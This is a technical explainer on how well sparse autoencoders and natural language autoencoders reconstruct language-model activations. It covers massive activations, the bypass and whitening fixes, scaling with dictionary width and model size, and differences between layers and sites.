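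One objection to content FVU is that PC1 is part of the activation and the language model needs it. When Delisle and Tan replaced each token's value along PC1 with the average, Llama 3.1 8B's loss rose from 2.60 to 4.61 and Qwen's from 2.58 to 8.44. But PC1 seems to carry very little information about the text. Replacing it with the average for that position in the passage left Llama's loss at 2.60 and raised GPT-2's by only 0.004. Classifiers for topic or sentiment were also about as accurate without PC1. Qwen is a partial exception, since its loss still rose to 4.44 with the position average. This may be because its massive activations also occur at positions that vary from text to text.

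Delisle and Tan came close to changing only PC1's share of variance in an experiment on DINOv2, an image model with the same kind of massive activations. They moved the output of 50 neurons into an extra token that the SAE doesn't have to reconstruct, which cut PC1's share in the remaining activations from 96% to 4%. Content FVU rose only from 0.343 to 0.429, but total FVU rose from 0.013 to 0.415, as if the activations had become about 30 times harder to reconstruct.

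### Removing PC1 before training

Delisle and Tan propose a repair called bypass. They find PC1 from the training activations, subtract each activation's component along it, and train the SAE on what remains. When they use the SAE, they add the original component back to the reconstruction, so the language model still receives the signal its attention sinks rely on.

Bypass lowers content FVU in all nine models, by between 0.8% and 33.9%. It also lowers the splice cost, the rise in prediction loss.

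| Subject model | Content FVU, standard | Content FVU, bypass | Reduction | Splice cost, standard | Splice cost, bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.113 | 0.112 | 0.9% | 0.176 | 0.175 |
| GPT-2 | 0.141 | 0.137 | 2.2% | 0.081 | 0.074 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.149 | 0.147 | 1.4% | 0.159 | 0.147 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.208 | 0.206 | 1.2% | 0.089 | 0.084 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.217 | 0.215 | 0.8% | 0.080 | 0.078 |
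| Pythia 1.4B | 0.227 | 0.223 | 1.6% | 0.108 | 0.097 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.255 | 0.243 | 4.9% | 0.089 | 0.086 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.284 | 0.278 | 1.9% | 0.238 | 0.213 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.330 | 0.218 | 33.9% | 0.115 | 0.065 |

With bypass, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B have almost the same content FVU, 0.218 and 0.215. The large gap between these two models of equal width therefore came mostly from the effect of massive activations on SAE training. In Qwen, the massive activations made the total score look much better but made the reconstruction of everything else worse.

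Ranking the models by splice cost gives a different order from ranking them by total FVU or content FVU. Gemma 2 9B has the highest total FVU but the lowest splice cost with standard SAEs, and Pythia 70M has the lowest content FVU but the second-highest splice cost. Content FVU corrects for one dominant direction, but it still weights every other direction by its variance, which may not reflect how much the model uses that direction.

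The likely reason for the improvement is that a standard SAE uses up its code on PC1. On tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active features point at least slightly along PC1 (with a squared cosine of 0.01 or more) in GPT-2, Pythia 1.4B and Qwen. A single feature pointing exactly along PC1 would do, but TopK training has no reason to prefer it. Suppose PC1 is v and u is a direction at right angles to it. Two features that point 60 degrees to either side of v have directions

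½v + 0.87u and ½v − 0.87u

Giving each the value a produces exactly av, because the sideways parts cancel. Many other combinations also give zero squared error.

In Qwen, the problem extends beyond the massive tokens. These make up under 2% of the test tokens and, based on the errors Delisle and Tan report, account for about a quarter of the content error. On ordinary tokens, an average of 27 of the 64 active features still point partly along PC1, compared with about 3 in GPT-2 and 1 in Pythia 1.4B. This helps explain why Qwen gains so much more from bypass than the other models do. Two thirds of its improvement comes from the massive tokens and one third from ordinary ones.

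Bypass has a small advantage in this comparison because it stores the PC1 value as a 65th number. To check whether this mattered, Delisle and Tan retrained four of the SAEs with 63 features plus the PC1 value. Qwen kept 99.4% of its improvement, and GPT-2, Pythia 1.4B and Gemma 2 2B kept between 68% and 80%.

This explanation is incomplete. In another experiment on GPT-2, Delisle and Tan started training with one feature already pointing along PC1. The number of features partly aligned with PC1 fell from 65 to 1. That should have freed the same capacity, but content FVU rose from 0.149 to 0.165. More of the dictionary went unused in these runs, which may have cancelled any benefit.

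### Different runs rebuild PC1 differently

Many combinations of features can rebuild PC1, so SAEs that start from different random values learn different combinations. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the language model's loss rose when they set each feature to zero. In five of the models, between 43 and 48 of the 50 most important features had no close match in another training run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features picked at random. The features that rebuild PC1 rank high because removing one leaves nothing to cancel the parts of the others that don't point along PC1.

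In the affected models, bypass raises the proportion of top-50 features with a match from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. A penalty on the size of the feature values also raises it, because using several partly aligned features requires larger total values than using one aligned feature. On GPT-2, this penalty raised the proportion from 6.4% to 94.9% but lowered content FVU only from 0.1394 to 0.1387. Making the important features reproducible therefore does little by itself to improve reconstruction, at least on GPT-2.

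### Whitening as an alternative

Whitening divides the activation's component along each principal component by roughly its standard deviation, so that all directions have similar variance. Researchers train the SAE on the whitened activations and reverse the scaling afterwards. Whitening lowered content error by 39.4% and bypass by 37.6% on Qwen 2.5 7B, with both methods using 64 numbers per token.

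Total FVU, however, falls from 0.00040 with the standard SAE to 0.00025 with bypass and rises to 0.00096 with whitening, 2.4 times the standard value. Whitening makes accuracy along PC1 much less important during training, and a small relative error along PC1 is still large in absolute terms. Total FVU therefore ranks whitening last of the three, but Qwen's prediction loss is lower with whitening or bypass (2.465 for both) than with the standard SAE (2.505).

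Whitening doesn't help every model. Delisle and Tan found that on Gemma 2 2B, where PC1 is less dominant, it raised content FVU slightly, from 0.198 to 0.200. Other studies of whitening also report mixed effects on reconstruction and usefulness.

### When massive activations matter less

Removing the first token of each passage fixes the problem in some models but barely helps in others. When Delisle and Tan recalculated the PC1 share without that token, it fell from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 97% to 4% in GPT-2, but only from 99.9% to 99.7% in Qwen 2.5 7B and from 96% to 92% in Pythia 1.4B. Even in Llama, the share was still 91% after they dropped the first position if the text lacked the special start token that the tokenizer normally adds.

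Passage length also affects the score, because longer passages contain fewer first tokens for the same amount of text. For a released SAE for Pythia 160M, total FVU rises about fivefold, from 0.024 on passages of 128 tokens to 0.119 on passages of 2,049 tokens, while content FVU hardly changes, from 0.194 to 0.178. The short passages in Delisle and Tan's main experiment probably make PC1 more dominant than it would be in ordinary use, at least for models whose massive activations are mainly on first tokens.

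Many published SAEs avoid most of the effect through normalisation or filtering. Delisle and Tan calculated the ratio of content FVU to total FVU for several released collections. The median ratio is between 1.02 and 1.05 for each of Google's Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, so their total scores are close to their content scores. OpenAI's code rescales every activation to the same length before encoding. For one of these SAEs, the ratio is 1.03 on the rescaled activations and 10.9 on the original ones.

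Qwen-Scope, a collection of SAEs for the Qwen family, has a median ratio of 98.8 when the test includes all tokens. Its developers removed extremely large activations from the training data, so the SAEs reconstruct those activations badly. At one early layer of Qwen3 8B, the total FVU is above 1, which is worse than always guessing the mean. Leaving out the 0.8% of tokens with the largest activations lowers the ratio to about 1.03 at the early and middle layers. SAEs trained on filtered data can therefore get sensible scores when the test uses the same filter.

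The median ratio for Gemma Scope 2's Gemma 3 1B SAEs is 2.1, even with the start token excluded. This affects how to read Gemma 3's lead in the comparison by Ognev and colleagues, where its SAE left 13% of total variance unexplained and the Llama 3.2 SAE left 19%. If the same ratio applied to their layer and text, Gemma 3's 13% would correspond to about 28% of the content variance. The Llama figure might rise too, so the order would not necessarily reverse, but a lead of a few hundredths in FVE is too small to interpret without each model's PC1 share.

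Massive activations are less likely to explain differences between NLA scores, because the rescaling used in those scores gives a token with a massive activation about the same weight as any other token. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 probably has a lower FVE for another reason.

With PC1 excluded from the calculation, the standard SAEs still leave between 11% and 33% of content variance unexplained, and bypass reduces this only to between 11% and 28%. The SAEs do much better than simpler methods with the same number of values. When Delisle and Tan used the 64 principal components after PC1 instead of a learned dictionary, they left between 34% and 74% unexplained. The models with the widest activations, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, still have the highest content FVU after bypass.

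## Are larger models with wider activations harder to reconstruct?

With the same number of active features, SAEs usually leave more of a larger model's activations unexplained. Much of this gap probably comes from holding that number fixed, which is a tighter limit when the activations vary in more directions.

It is also hard to tell which aspect of size matters, because models with wide activations nearly always have more parameters (the weights learned in training). In a standard design, the parameter count grows roughly with the number of layers times d². Larger models may also represent more distinct features, though nobody can count these directly. As a rough indication, *ScopeSAE* (2026), which presents a method for finding features across a model's layers, reports 433 interpretable features in Qwen 2.5 0.5B and 14,022 in Llama 3.1 8B, or 32 times as many for 16 times the parameters.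 However, the two models come from different families, some settings differ between them, and the count can never exceed the size of the dictionary.

### How error falls as the dictionary widens

Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of many sizes on GPT-4 and found that their error follows a formula in the dictionary width n and the number of active features k:

L(n,k) = A(k) n^(−α(k)) + B(k)

L is the FVU, calculated after rescaling every activation to length 1. The first term is the reducible error, which shrinks as the dictionary widens. A(k) sets its overall size, and the width exponent α(k) sets how fast it shrinks. B(k) is the floor, the error that would remain at that k however wide the dictionary became. Rearranging their fitted equation gives

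A(k) = 0.61 k^0.26

α(k) = 0.017 + 0.042 ln k

B(k) = 0.27 k^(−0.085)

At k = 50, ln k is 3.91, so α is 0.017 + 0.042 × 3.91 = 0.181. Doubling the width cuts the reducible error by about 12%, because 2^(−0.181) is 0.88. Halving the reducible error requires multiplying the width by 2^(1/0.181), or about 46.

The total error falls even more slowly because widening the dictionary doesn't change the floor. The table shows what the formula gives for a dictionary of 131,072 features.

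| k | Width exponent | Extra width needed to halve reducible error | Reducible error | Floor | Total FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.163 | 71 times | 0.220 | 0.199 | 0.419 |
| 50 | 0.181 | 46 times | 0.198 | 0.192 | 0.390 |
| 128 | 0.221 | 23 times | 0.159 | 0.177 | 0.336 |

At k = 50, the floor makes up about half of the total, so doubling the dictionary's width lowers the total by only 6%. Doubling k to 100 lowers it from 0.39 to 0.35. Matching that with width alone would take a dictionary about 3.6 times as wide. The number of active features therefore has a large effect on any comparison between models.

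The formula fits much better with a floor, which Gao and colleagues didn't initially expect because a wide enough dictionary could in principle reconstruct anything. They tentatively suggest that activations mix components with different amounts of structure, some of them close to random noise. The floor is extrapolated from the dictionaries they trained, so it doesn't prove that the remaining error can't be removed.

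SAEs trained on different kinds of vectors have similar width exponents. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports exponents of 0.12 to 0.18, rising with k, for vectors that each summarise a whole scientific abstract. The GPT-4 formula gives 0.13 to 0.19 for k between 16 and 64. The fits aren't strictly comparable, because the one for abstracts has no floor term.

### The experiment on subject models of different sizes

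Gao and colleagues tested how the size of the subject model affects reconstruction by training SAEs on a series of models that share GPT-4's architecture and training setup. They kept k at 32, took activations five sixths of the way through each model, and used 64-token passages. At the same dictionary width, larger subject models had higher error, so they needed wider dictionaries to match the error of smaller ones. Their width exponents were also smaller, so widening the dictionary helped them less.

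A smaller exponent makes the extra width grow as the target error falls. Suppose that two subject models have the same A and no floor, with exponents of 0.20 and 0.15 (invented values, for illustration). Setting their errors equal gives

n₂ = n₁^(0.20/0.15) = n₁^(4/3)

Matching the error of a 10,000-feature dictionary on the first model takes about 215,000 features on the second, or 22 times as many. Matching the error of a million-feature dictionary on the first takes 100 million features on the second.

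The paper reports this result in one sentence and a plot, without numbers for how much more width the larger models needed. It also doesn't show how many more active features would have closed the gap, because k was fixed at 32. Gao and colleagues label the subject models by training compute rather than by d, so we can't use the plot to separate the effect of activation dimension from that of other properties that grow with scale.

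This comparison is still the best evidence that model size affects reconstruction, since the subject models differ in little else. Massive activations probably had little effect on the comparison because of the rescaling.

### Why a fixed k favours small models

With k = 64, the number of active features is 8.3% of the number of dimensions at d = 768 but only 1.6% at d = 4,096. If activations varied equally in every direction, 64 fixed directions could capture only these shares of the variance. An SAE does far better because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and it can use different features for each token. But at d = 4,096, the same 64 values still have to describe a vector with more than five times as many entries.

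Widening the dictionary in proportion to d makes up for only a little of this. An SAE conveys information through the values of its active features and through which features are active. There are about 2^444 ways to choose 64 features from 3,072 (four times 768), so the choice can carry up to about 444 bits. Choosing 64 from 16,384 (four times 4,096) can carry up to about 600 bits, which is only 35% more for an activation more than five times as long.

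Researchers can avoid this by increasing k along with d, but then they are asking a different question. The table shows three ways to extend an SAE with k = 64 and n = 4d from a model with d = 768 to one with d = 4,096.

| Held fixed | Active features at d = 4,096 | Dictionary width at d = 4,096 | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| k and n | 64 | 3,072 | How well does a code of exactly the same size describe each model? |
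| k and n/d | 64 | 16,384 | Can the same number of features per token describe a wider activation if the dictionary grows with it? |
| k/d and n/d | 341 | 16,384 | Can an SAE compress both models' activations by the same proportion with the same accuracy? |

A fixed k suits researchers who want to read the features, because a token is harder to interpret when more features are active. A fixed k/d is better for asking whether larger models have less compressible activations, but the codes become hard to read as d grows. At d = 8,192, the same proportion would mean 683 active features, while Karvonen and colleagues give a typical range of 20 to 200.

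Fixing n/d, the ratio of dictionary size to activation width, doesn't ensure that the dictionary covers the same fraction of each model's features. If the number of features grows faster than d, a dictionary of 4d entries will miss a larger share of them in the larger model.

A small model can also get an unusually good score when k is a large fraction of d. Gao and colleagues found that their trends for GPT-2 small, with d = 768, began to bend at about k = 256 and no longer held at k = 512. At that point many features were active on a large share of tokens, much like principal components, and widening the dictionary made far less difference.

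The released SAE collections differ in whether dictionary width grows with activation width. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) uses n = 16d for all its dense models, with k = 50 or 100, so at k = 50 the number of active features falls from 2.4% of d in Qwen3 1.7B to 1.0% in Qwen3.5 27B. Google's *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* (2025) describes SAEs for five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270M to 27B parameters, and the collection offers the same dictionary widths for each size. Comparing scores across model sizes would therefore measure a different effect of size in each collection, even if both used the same definition of FVU.

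### What happens within one model family

Comparing models from one family removes many differences in architecture and training data. In Delisle and Tan's results, content FVU more than doubles from the smallest Pythia model to the largest but hardly changes between the two Gemma 2 models.

Their baseline of 64 principal components helps explain the difference. It uses the same directions for every token, so it measures how concentrated each model's variance is, independently of SAE training.

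| Subject model | d | k/d | Content FVU, 64 principal components | Content FVU, SAE | SAE error as share of principal-component error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 512 | 12.5% | 0.336 | 0.116 | 34.5% |
| Pythia 160M | 768 | 8.3% | 0.439 | 0.151 | 34.5% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 | 3.1% | 0.660 | 0.229 | 34.7% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 4,096 | 1.6% | 0.745 | 0.282 | 37.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 2.8% | 0.523 | 0.207 | 39.6% |
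| Gemma 2 9B | 3,584 | 1.8% | 0.522 | 0.210 | 40.3% |

The last column is nearly constant within each family. In Pythia, the SAE leaves about 35% as much error as the principal components do, except in the largest model, where it leaves 38%. Most of the rise in SAE error therefore goes along with 64 principal components explaining less of the variance in the larger models. Gemma 2 9B has 56% more dimensions than Gemma 2 2B and over three times the parameters, but 64 principal components leave the same 52% of the variance unexplained in both, and the SAE errors are almost the same.

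Another experiment on GPT-2 gives a rough estimate of how much the fixed k contributes. When Delisle and Tan halved k from 64 to 32 without changing the dictionary width, content FVU rose 23%, from 0.149 to 0.183. Going from Pythia 160M to Pythia 6.9B at k = 64 divides k/d by 5.3, equivalent to about 2.4 halvings. If each halving raised the error by 23%, Pythia 160M's content FVU of 0.149 would become about 0.25. Pythia 6.9B's measured value is 0.284, so the lower k/d could account for roughly three quarters of the increase. This assumes that GPT-2's response to a single halving applies to a different model family and over a wider range, so the estimate gives only the order of magnitude.

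Some of the remaining difference may come from training. Every SAE in this comparison was trained on the same five million tokens, even though Pythia 6.9B's dictionary has eight times as many features as Pythia 70M's. Gao and colleagues found that on GPT-2 small, the number of tokens needed for training to converge grows roughly as n^0.6, where n is the number of features. By that rule, a dictionary eight times as wide needs about 3.5 times as many tokens.

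Larger models are not always harder to reconstruct when difficulty is measured by splice cost, which is how much reconstruction worsens the subject model's predictions. Splice cost falls with size from Pythia 70M to Pythia 1.4B but is highest in Pythia 6.9B, and it is lower in the larger Gemma 2 model than in the smaller one.

### When a larger model seems to do better

The research log *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* contains a seemingly stronger counterexample. Its SAEs for the middle layers of three Pythia models have k = 8 and n = 32d.

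| Subject model | d | FVE | Average cosine | Error length / activation length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 512 | 0.810 | 0.856 | 0.506 |
| Pythia 160M | 768 | 0.907 | 0.869 | 0.485 |
| Pythia 410M | 1,024 | 0.961 | 0.809 | 0.574 |

FVE rises steadily with size, but the other two measures are worst for the largest model. In a parallel set of runs on the 70M and 410M models, the 410M model had 3.7 times the squared error per token and 18 times the variance of the 70M model. The unexplained fraction therefore fell even though the error grew. Nearly all the variance in the 410M model's middle layers lies along one direction, so the massive-activation effect is probably the cause again.

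The log also includes estimates of how many active features each model needs to keep its prediction loss from rising by more than 10%. At the middle layer, the estimate is 117 for Pythia 70M and 188 for Pythia 410M. At an early layer, it is 62 and 107. The larger model needs 1.6 to 1.7 times as many features, which makes it harder to reconstruct at a fixed k. But its activations have twice as many dimensions, so the number it needs is a smaller fraction of d, at 18% compared with 23% at the middle layer and 10% compared with 12% at the early one. The larger model would therefore have been easier to reconstruct at a fixed k/d.

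Even for a fixed k, the result depends on the amount of training. With k = 32 and 10 million training tokens, replacing the middle-layer activations with reconstructions raised the loss by 27% in Pythia 70M and 29% in Pythia 410M. With 100 million tokens, the increases were 10% and 8%, which reversed the order. The log has only one training run per setting, and a difference of two percentage points may not replicate. The results still show that training too briefly can make larger models look harder to reconstruct than they are.

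The choice of layer can also affect reconstruction more than a modest difference in model size. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which tests a way of storing dictionaries with fewer parameters, includes SAEs with k = 64 on two Pythia models. The lowest relative error across its dictionary types is 0.34 at layer 3 of Pythia 70M, compared with 0.44 at layer 4 and 0.33 at layer 8 of Pythia 160M. Pythia 160M could therefore look harder to reconstruct than Pythia 70M at layer 4, or slightly easier at layer 8.

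### Is the activation dimension itself responsible?

Making a vector longer doesn't in itself make it harder to reconstruct. Suppose we add 3,328 zeros to each of GPT-2's 768-dimensional activations, giving them 4,096 dimensions. 64 active features now equal 1.6% of the number of dimensions instead of 8.3%. But we could add the same zeros to every direction in the dictionary, and the SAE would reconstruct the vectors exactly as well as before. Extra dimensions make reconstruction harder only if the activations vary in them in ways that the existing features can't predict.

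Even when d is the same, differences in structure can have a large effect on reconstruction. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on random noise with 768 dimensions, the same number as in GPT-2 small. The width exponent was 0.04 for the noise and about 0.26 for GPT-2 small. At those rates, halving the reducible error takes about 14 times the width for GPT-2 small and 34 million times for the noise. Dictionary features are useful because the same patterns recur in many activations, and random noise has no recurring patterns to learn.

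The comparison between models is consistent with this explanation but doesn't rule out others. Delisle and Tan's bypass results include three pairs of models with the same d, and content FVU differs by less than 0.04 within each pair. That could suggest an effect of d, but the two models in each pair also have similar parameter counts. Also, Pythia 1.4B (d = 2,048) has a slightly higher content FVU than Gemma 2 9B (d = 3,584).

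The evidence therefore suggests that more complex activations are harder to reconstruct. An activation is more complex when its variance is spread over more directions and less of that variation follows recurring patterns. Larger models usually have more complex activations, and the activation width d limits how complex they can be. None of these experiments shows that d affects reconstruction beyond setting this limit.

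Qwen3 1.7B and Qwen3 30B-A3B, both covered by *Qwen-Scope*, would allow a more direct test. Both have d = 2,048, and the collection includes SAEs for both with k = 50 and about 32,000 features. The second is a mixture-of-experts model with around 18 times as many parameters, but it uses only about 3 billion of them on each token. If its content FVU were clearly higher at the same relative depth and on the same text, a difference in d or k/d could not be the cause. Similar scores would suggest that total parameter count matters little by itself. Neither result would be conclusive, because the two models also have different architectures.

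## Which layers and which parts of a model are easiest to reconstruct?

The easiest layer to reconstruct varies between language models. Where researchers have SAEs for many layers of a model, most layers are reconstructed fairly well, but the runs of layers with worse reconstruction are at different depths in different models. Reconstruction quality also depends on the part of the layer, and the two largest studies reached different conclusions about which part is easiest.

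### Scores from the first layer to the last

Cagnetta and Acevedo measured how well released SAEs reconstruct activations at different depths in five models: Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B, Pythia 160M, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B. They used 300 samples from each of two text collections and got nearly the same values on both. The SAEs recover more than 70% of the activations' squared length at every layer of every model, and more than 80% at most layers. The lowest values are for Llama 3 8B and the later layers of Qwen3 8B.

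These scores exclude massive activations. At each layer, Cagnetta and Acevedo dropped every token whose activation had a squared length more than 20 times the median. This removed less than 1% of tokens and changed the score by less than 0.03 for four of the models. But in Qwen3 8B, the dropped tokens accounted for essentially all of the reconstruction error at layers 6 to 15. Including them would have made a different part of Qwen's network look hardest to reconstruct.

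The formula also doesn't subtract the mean activation, so a flat profile doesn't guarantee a flat FVE. If s is the squared length of the mean activation divided by the average squared length, then

FVU = (1 − score) / (1 − s)

A layer with a score of 0.8 has an FVE of 0.78 if s is 0.1, but only 0.5 if s is 0.6. Because s can vary between layers of the same model, the layer with the highest score may not have the highest FVE.

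The five profiles also don't show which model is easiest to reconstruct, because the SAEs come from three developers. The two Gemma models have JumpReLU SAEs from Google, while the others have TopK SAEs from EleutherAI or Qwen. The low scores for Llama 3 8B could reflect its activations or the way EleutherAI trained the SAEs.

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) provides a cleaner comparison of layers because it uses one recipe at all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and all 42 of Gemma 2 9B. It does subtract the mean, and it trains several SAEs at each layer with different average numbers of active features, so layers can be compared at the same sparsity. It describes performance as consistent and varying smoothly through both models.

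In the Pythia results from the previous section, neither early nor late layers were consistently easier to reconstruct. Pythia 70M and 410M needed a little over half as many active features at an early layer as at the middle layer to keep the rise in prediction loss within 10%. But the SAEs for Pythia 160M had a higher relative error at layer 4 than at layer 8. Both results could be right, since they use different measures.

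### What changes with depth

The vectors that enter the first layer should be easy for a wide dictionary to reconstruct. Ignoring position, each is the embedding of one token, so GPT-2 has only about 50,000 of them. A dictionary with one entry per token could reconstruct each vector with a single active feature. If the dictionary had far fewer entries than the vocabulary, it would have to build most embeddings from features that tokens share.

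Activations in the early layers depend mostly on the current token and its neighbours. SAE features there tend to stay on for one token at a time, and for longer in deeper layers. Cagnetta and Acevedo found that the 1,000 most active features in Gemma 2 2B stay on for an average of 1.1 tokens at the first layer and 1.8 deeper in the network. In the deepest layers of all five models, the tokens of a passage share a component that may encode something like its topic.

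This shared content could make deep layers easier for an SAE, because a persistent feature can account for a relatively large share of the activation. In the last layer of Gemma 2 9B, one highly persistent feature accounted for a median of 1.2% of the activation's squared length, while a short-lived feature active on the same tokens accounted for 0.29%. The test used some of the layer's most persistent features, so the typical difference is probably smaller.

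Deep layers also combine information in ways that are harder to separate. Cagnetta and Acevedo tested this on their small model trained on artificial sentences, for which they knew every hidden variable. They fitted each activation as a sum of one contribution from each variable. In the first layer, a single variable could account for nearly all of an activation (97.5% in one example). In the fourth of the five layers, 30–50% of the variance at most positions didn't fit any such sum. An SAE could cover the remainder with features for particular combinations of variables, but that requires a wider dictionary.

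The last layers shift towards representing the model's output. At the final position in the same small model, the last layer's activation held more information about the next token (31% of the variance) than about the current one (7%). Its variance was also concentrated in far fewer directions than in the earlier layers. This concentration should make the activation easier for an SAE to reconstruct, but the large part of it that doesn't fit a simple sum should make it harder. Even this controlled example therefore doesn't settle whether last layers are easier to reconstruct.

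The last layer also seems unusual in a full-sized model. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) trained SAEs at all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, then tested them on the chat-trained version using 4,000 chat histories. Neither the loss added by splicing in the SAE's reconstructions nor the number of active features increased significantly, except at the last layer. This is probably because chat training changes which tokens the model predicts, and the last layer's activations are closest to those predictions.

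Activations also tend to get longer with depth, because every layer adds to the residual stream. Lieberum and colleagues report that activation lengths vary by several orders of magnitude across layers and sites. Multiplying all of a layer's activations by the same number doesn't change FVE, so greater length alone doesn't make a layer harder to reconstruct. But as layers add new vectors, information from earlier layers can become a smaller share of the total and count less toward FVE. If 30 layers each add a vector as long as the token's embedding, all at right angles to one another and to the embedding, the embedding makes up 1/31 of the squared length, or about 3%. An SAE could then lose the token's identity completely and still have an FVE of about 0.97, even if later layers needed that information. The geometry of the activations also changes with depth, which may explain part of the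 profile.

### Residual stream, attention output and feed-forward output

Researchers can also train an SAE on what one part of a layer adds to the residual stream. The attention output carries information gathered from other tokens, and the feed-forward (MLP) output carries the result of processing the current token. The two projects that trained SAEs on the residual stream and both of these outputs at every layer reached different conclusions about which is easiest to reconstruct.

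| | Gemma Scope | Llama Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Subject models | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Attention activations | taken before the attention block's final linear map | output of the attention block |
| Feed-forward activations | taken after an extra normalisation step | output of the feed-forward block |
| Variance score | mean subtracted | mean not subtracted |
| Variance explained | about the same at all three sites | usually highest for the residual stream |
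| Splice cost | highest for the residual stream | usually lowest for the residual stream |

Lieberum and colleagues suggest that their result arises because the output of one attention or feed-forward block is usually a small part of the residual stream. If the output's squared length is 1% of the stream's, and an SAE leaves 20% of it unexplained, the error is only 0.2% of the stream's squared length. An SAE on the stream itself with the same FVU makes an error 100 times as large, which is passed on to every later layer. SAEs with equal FVU at different sites can therefore damage the model's predictions by very different amounts.

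He et al. suggest instead that the residual stream is easier because several layers may build up a feature together. The output of any one block would then contain only a small piece of that feature, which could be hard for the SAE to distinguish from noise. This explanation is plausible, but it should also apply to Gemma 2, where the residual stream has no such advantage in variance scores.

The different formulas could explain the disagreement about variance if the mean activation in Llama's residual stream is large compared with the variation around it. They can't explain the disagreement about how much splicing in the reconstruction worsens the model's predictions, because that measure doesn't use the variance. Gemma 2 also normalises the output of each block before adding it to the stream, and Llama doesn't. The evidence doesn't show which of these differences is responsible, so a ranking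 of sites in one model is a poor guide to the ranking in another.

### One autoencoder for several layers

Training a separate SAE for every layer takes a lot of compute. *Group-SAE* (2024) proposes reducing this by training one SAE for each group of neighbouring layers. Sharing an SAE this way is reasonable because layers add to the residual stream without replacing it, so a feature that one layer writes stays there, in the same direction, until a later layer changes it.

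Reconstruction is still harder for a shared SAE than for a single-layer one. If the dictionary is no wider, features that exist at only one layer have to share its limited space with features from the other layers. Each feature also needs one direction that works at every layer in the group. SharedSAE avoided this second problem by giving each of its four models a separate encoder and decoder.

Differences in activation length can make a shared SAE look better than it is. Suppose an SAE serves two layers, and the activations vary 100 times as much at the later layer as at the earlier one. If it leaves 10% of the later layer's variance unexplained and 90% of the earlier layer's, the combined FVU is

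(0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 1) / (100 + 1) = 0.108

The SAE explains 89% of the variance in the two layers combined, although it hardly works at the earlier layer. Training also favors the later layer, because reducing the error there by one percentage point lowers the loss 100 times as much as the same improvement at the earlier layer. Rescaling each layer's activations to a common size before training would largely prevent this bias, but a fair comparison with single-layer SAEs also requires a separate score for each layer.

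A shared SAE is most likely to work for neighbouring layers in the middle of a model, where activations change gradually. The last layer is a poor candidate because it behaved so differently in the Llama Scope transfer test.

### Why natural language autoencoders use a layer two thirds of the way up

The released NLAs reconstruct layer 20 of 28 (71% of the way through) in Qwen 2.5 7B and layer 53 of 80 (66%) in Llama 3.3 70B. The NLA for Qwen3 8B in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* uses layer 24 of 36 (67%). Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe their choice only as a "middle-to-late layer" and don't explain it in terms of reconstruction.

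One possible reason is that a layer at this depth has combined information from the context but is not yet devoted entirely to predicting the next token. Its content may therefore be easier to describe in a few paragraphs than the details of spelling and position in early layers.

The design of the NLA may also favour later layers. The reconstructor stops at the layer being reconstructed, so it has 20 layers to turn the description into an activation for layer 20 of Qwen 2.5 7B, but would have only three for layer 3. An NLA might do badly on an early layer because its reconstructor is too shallow, even if the activations are simple. Giving the reconstructor the same number of layers in every test would separate the effect of its depth from the difficulty of reconstructing the activations.

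*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* found that the layer used to train an NLA was not always the most informative one. The paper tested the NLA trained on layer 24 of Qwen3 8B on activations from other layers. For six versions of the model trained to keep a secret word, the NLA's descriptions revealed the word more reliably from an early layer than from layer 24. The NLA also described a concept inserted at layer 12 more reliably from layer 12 or 18 than from layer 24. These tests measured which information appeared in the descriptions, not how FVE changed with depth.

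They then trained an NLA whose verbaliser receives activations from layers 8 to 35 at once. It was better than the original at finding the inserted concepts and secret words, and did about as well or better on the other tests. The reconstructor still rebuilds only layer 24, because they found no benefit from reconstructing additional layers. An FVE for this NLA wouldn't be directly comparable with the usual one, since its verbaliser receives more information than the scored activation contains.

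Another test suggests that the best layer depends on what researchers want to learn. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited descriptions of activations from a model writing a couplet, changing the planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", and put the reconstructions from the edited descriptions back into the model. This consistently changed the rhyme in Claude Haiku 3.5, where the NLA was trained at the layer in which earlier research had located the planning. The same replacement had no effect in Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers suggest that the plan in Opus may matter most at another layer, be spread across several tokens, or be reconstructed imperfectly.

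### Comparing two models at one layer each

If scores vary with depth, a comparison that uses one layer from each model may reflect differences between the layers instead of the models. This is a particular problem for SAEs from different research projects. For example, Anthropic used the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, while OpenAI used a layer five sixths of the way through GPT-4. It also affects small gaps in controlled studies, such as the SharedSAE comparison, which used one layer per model and found a difference of 0.061 in FVE between Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2. A different choice of layers might have widened, removed or reversed that difference.

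Researchers usually deal with this by matching relative depth, the fraction of layers that the activation has passed through. Lieberum and colleagues trained their widest Gemma 2 2B and 9B SAEs, and all of their Gemma 2 27B SAEs, about a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the model. Cagnetta and Acevedo's results give this approach some support. In all five of their models, how long features last increases with depth, mainly over the first half of the network, then levels off or declines slightly in the last quarter. These models have 12 to 42 layers, so the pattern seems to follow relative depth better than layer number.

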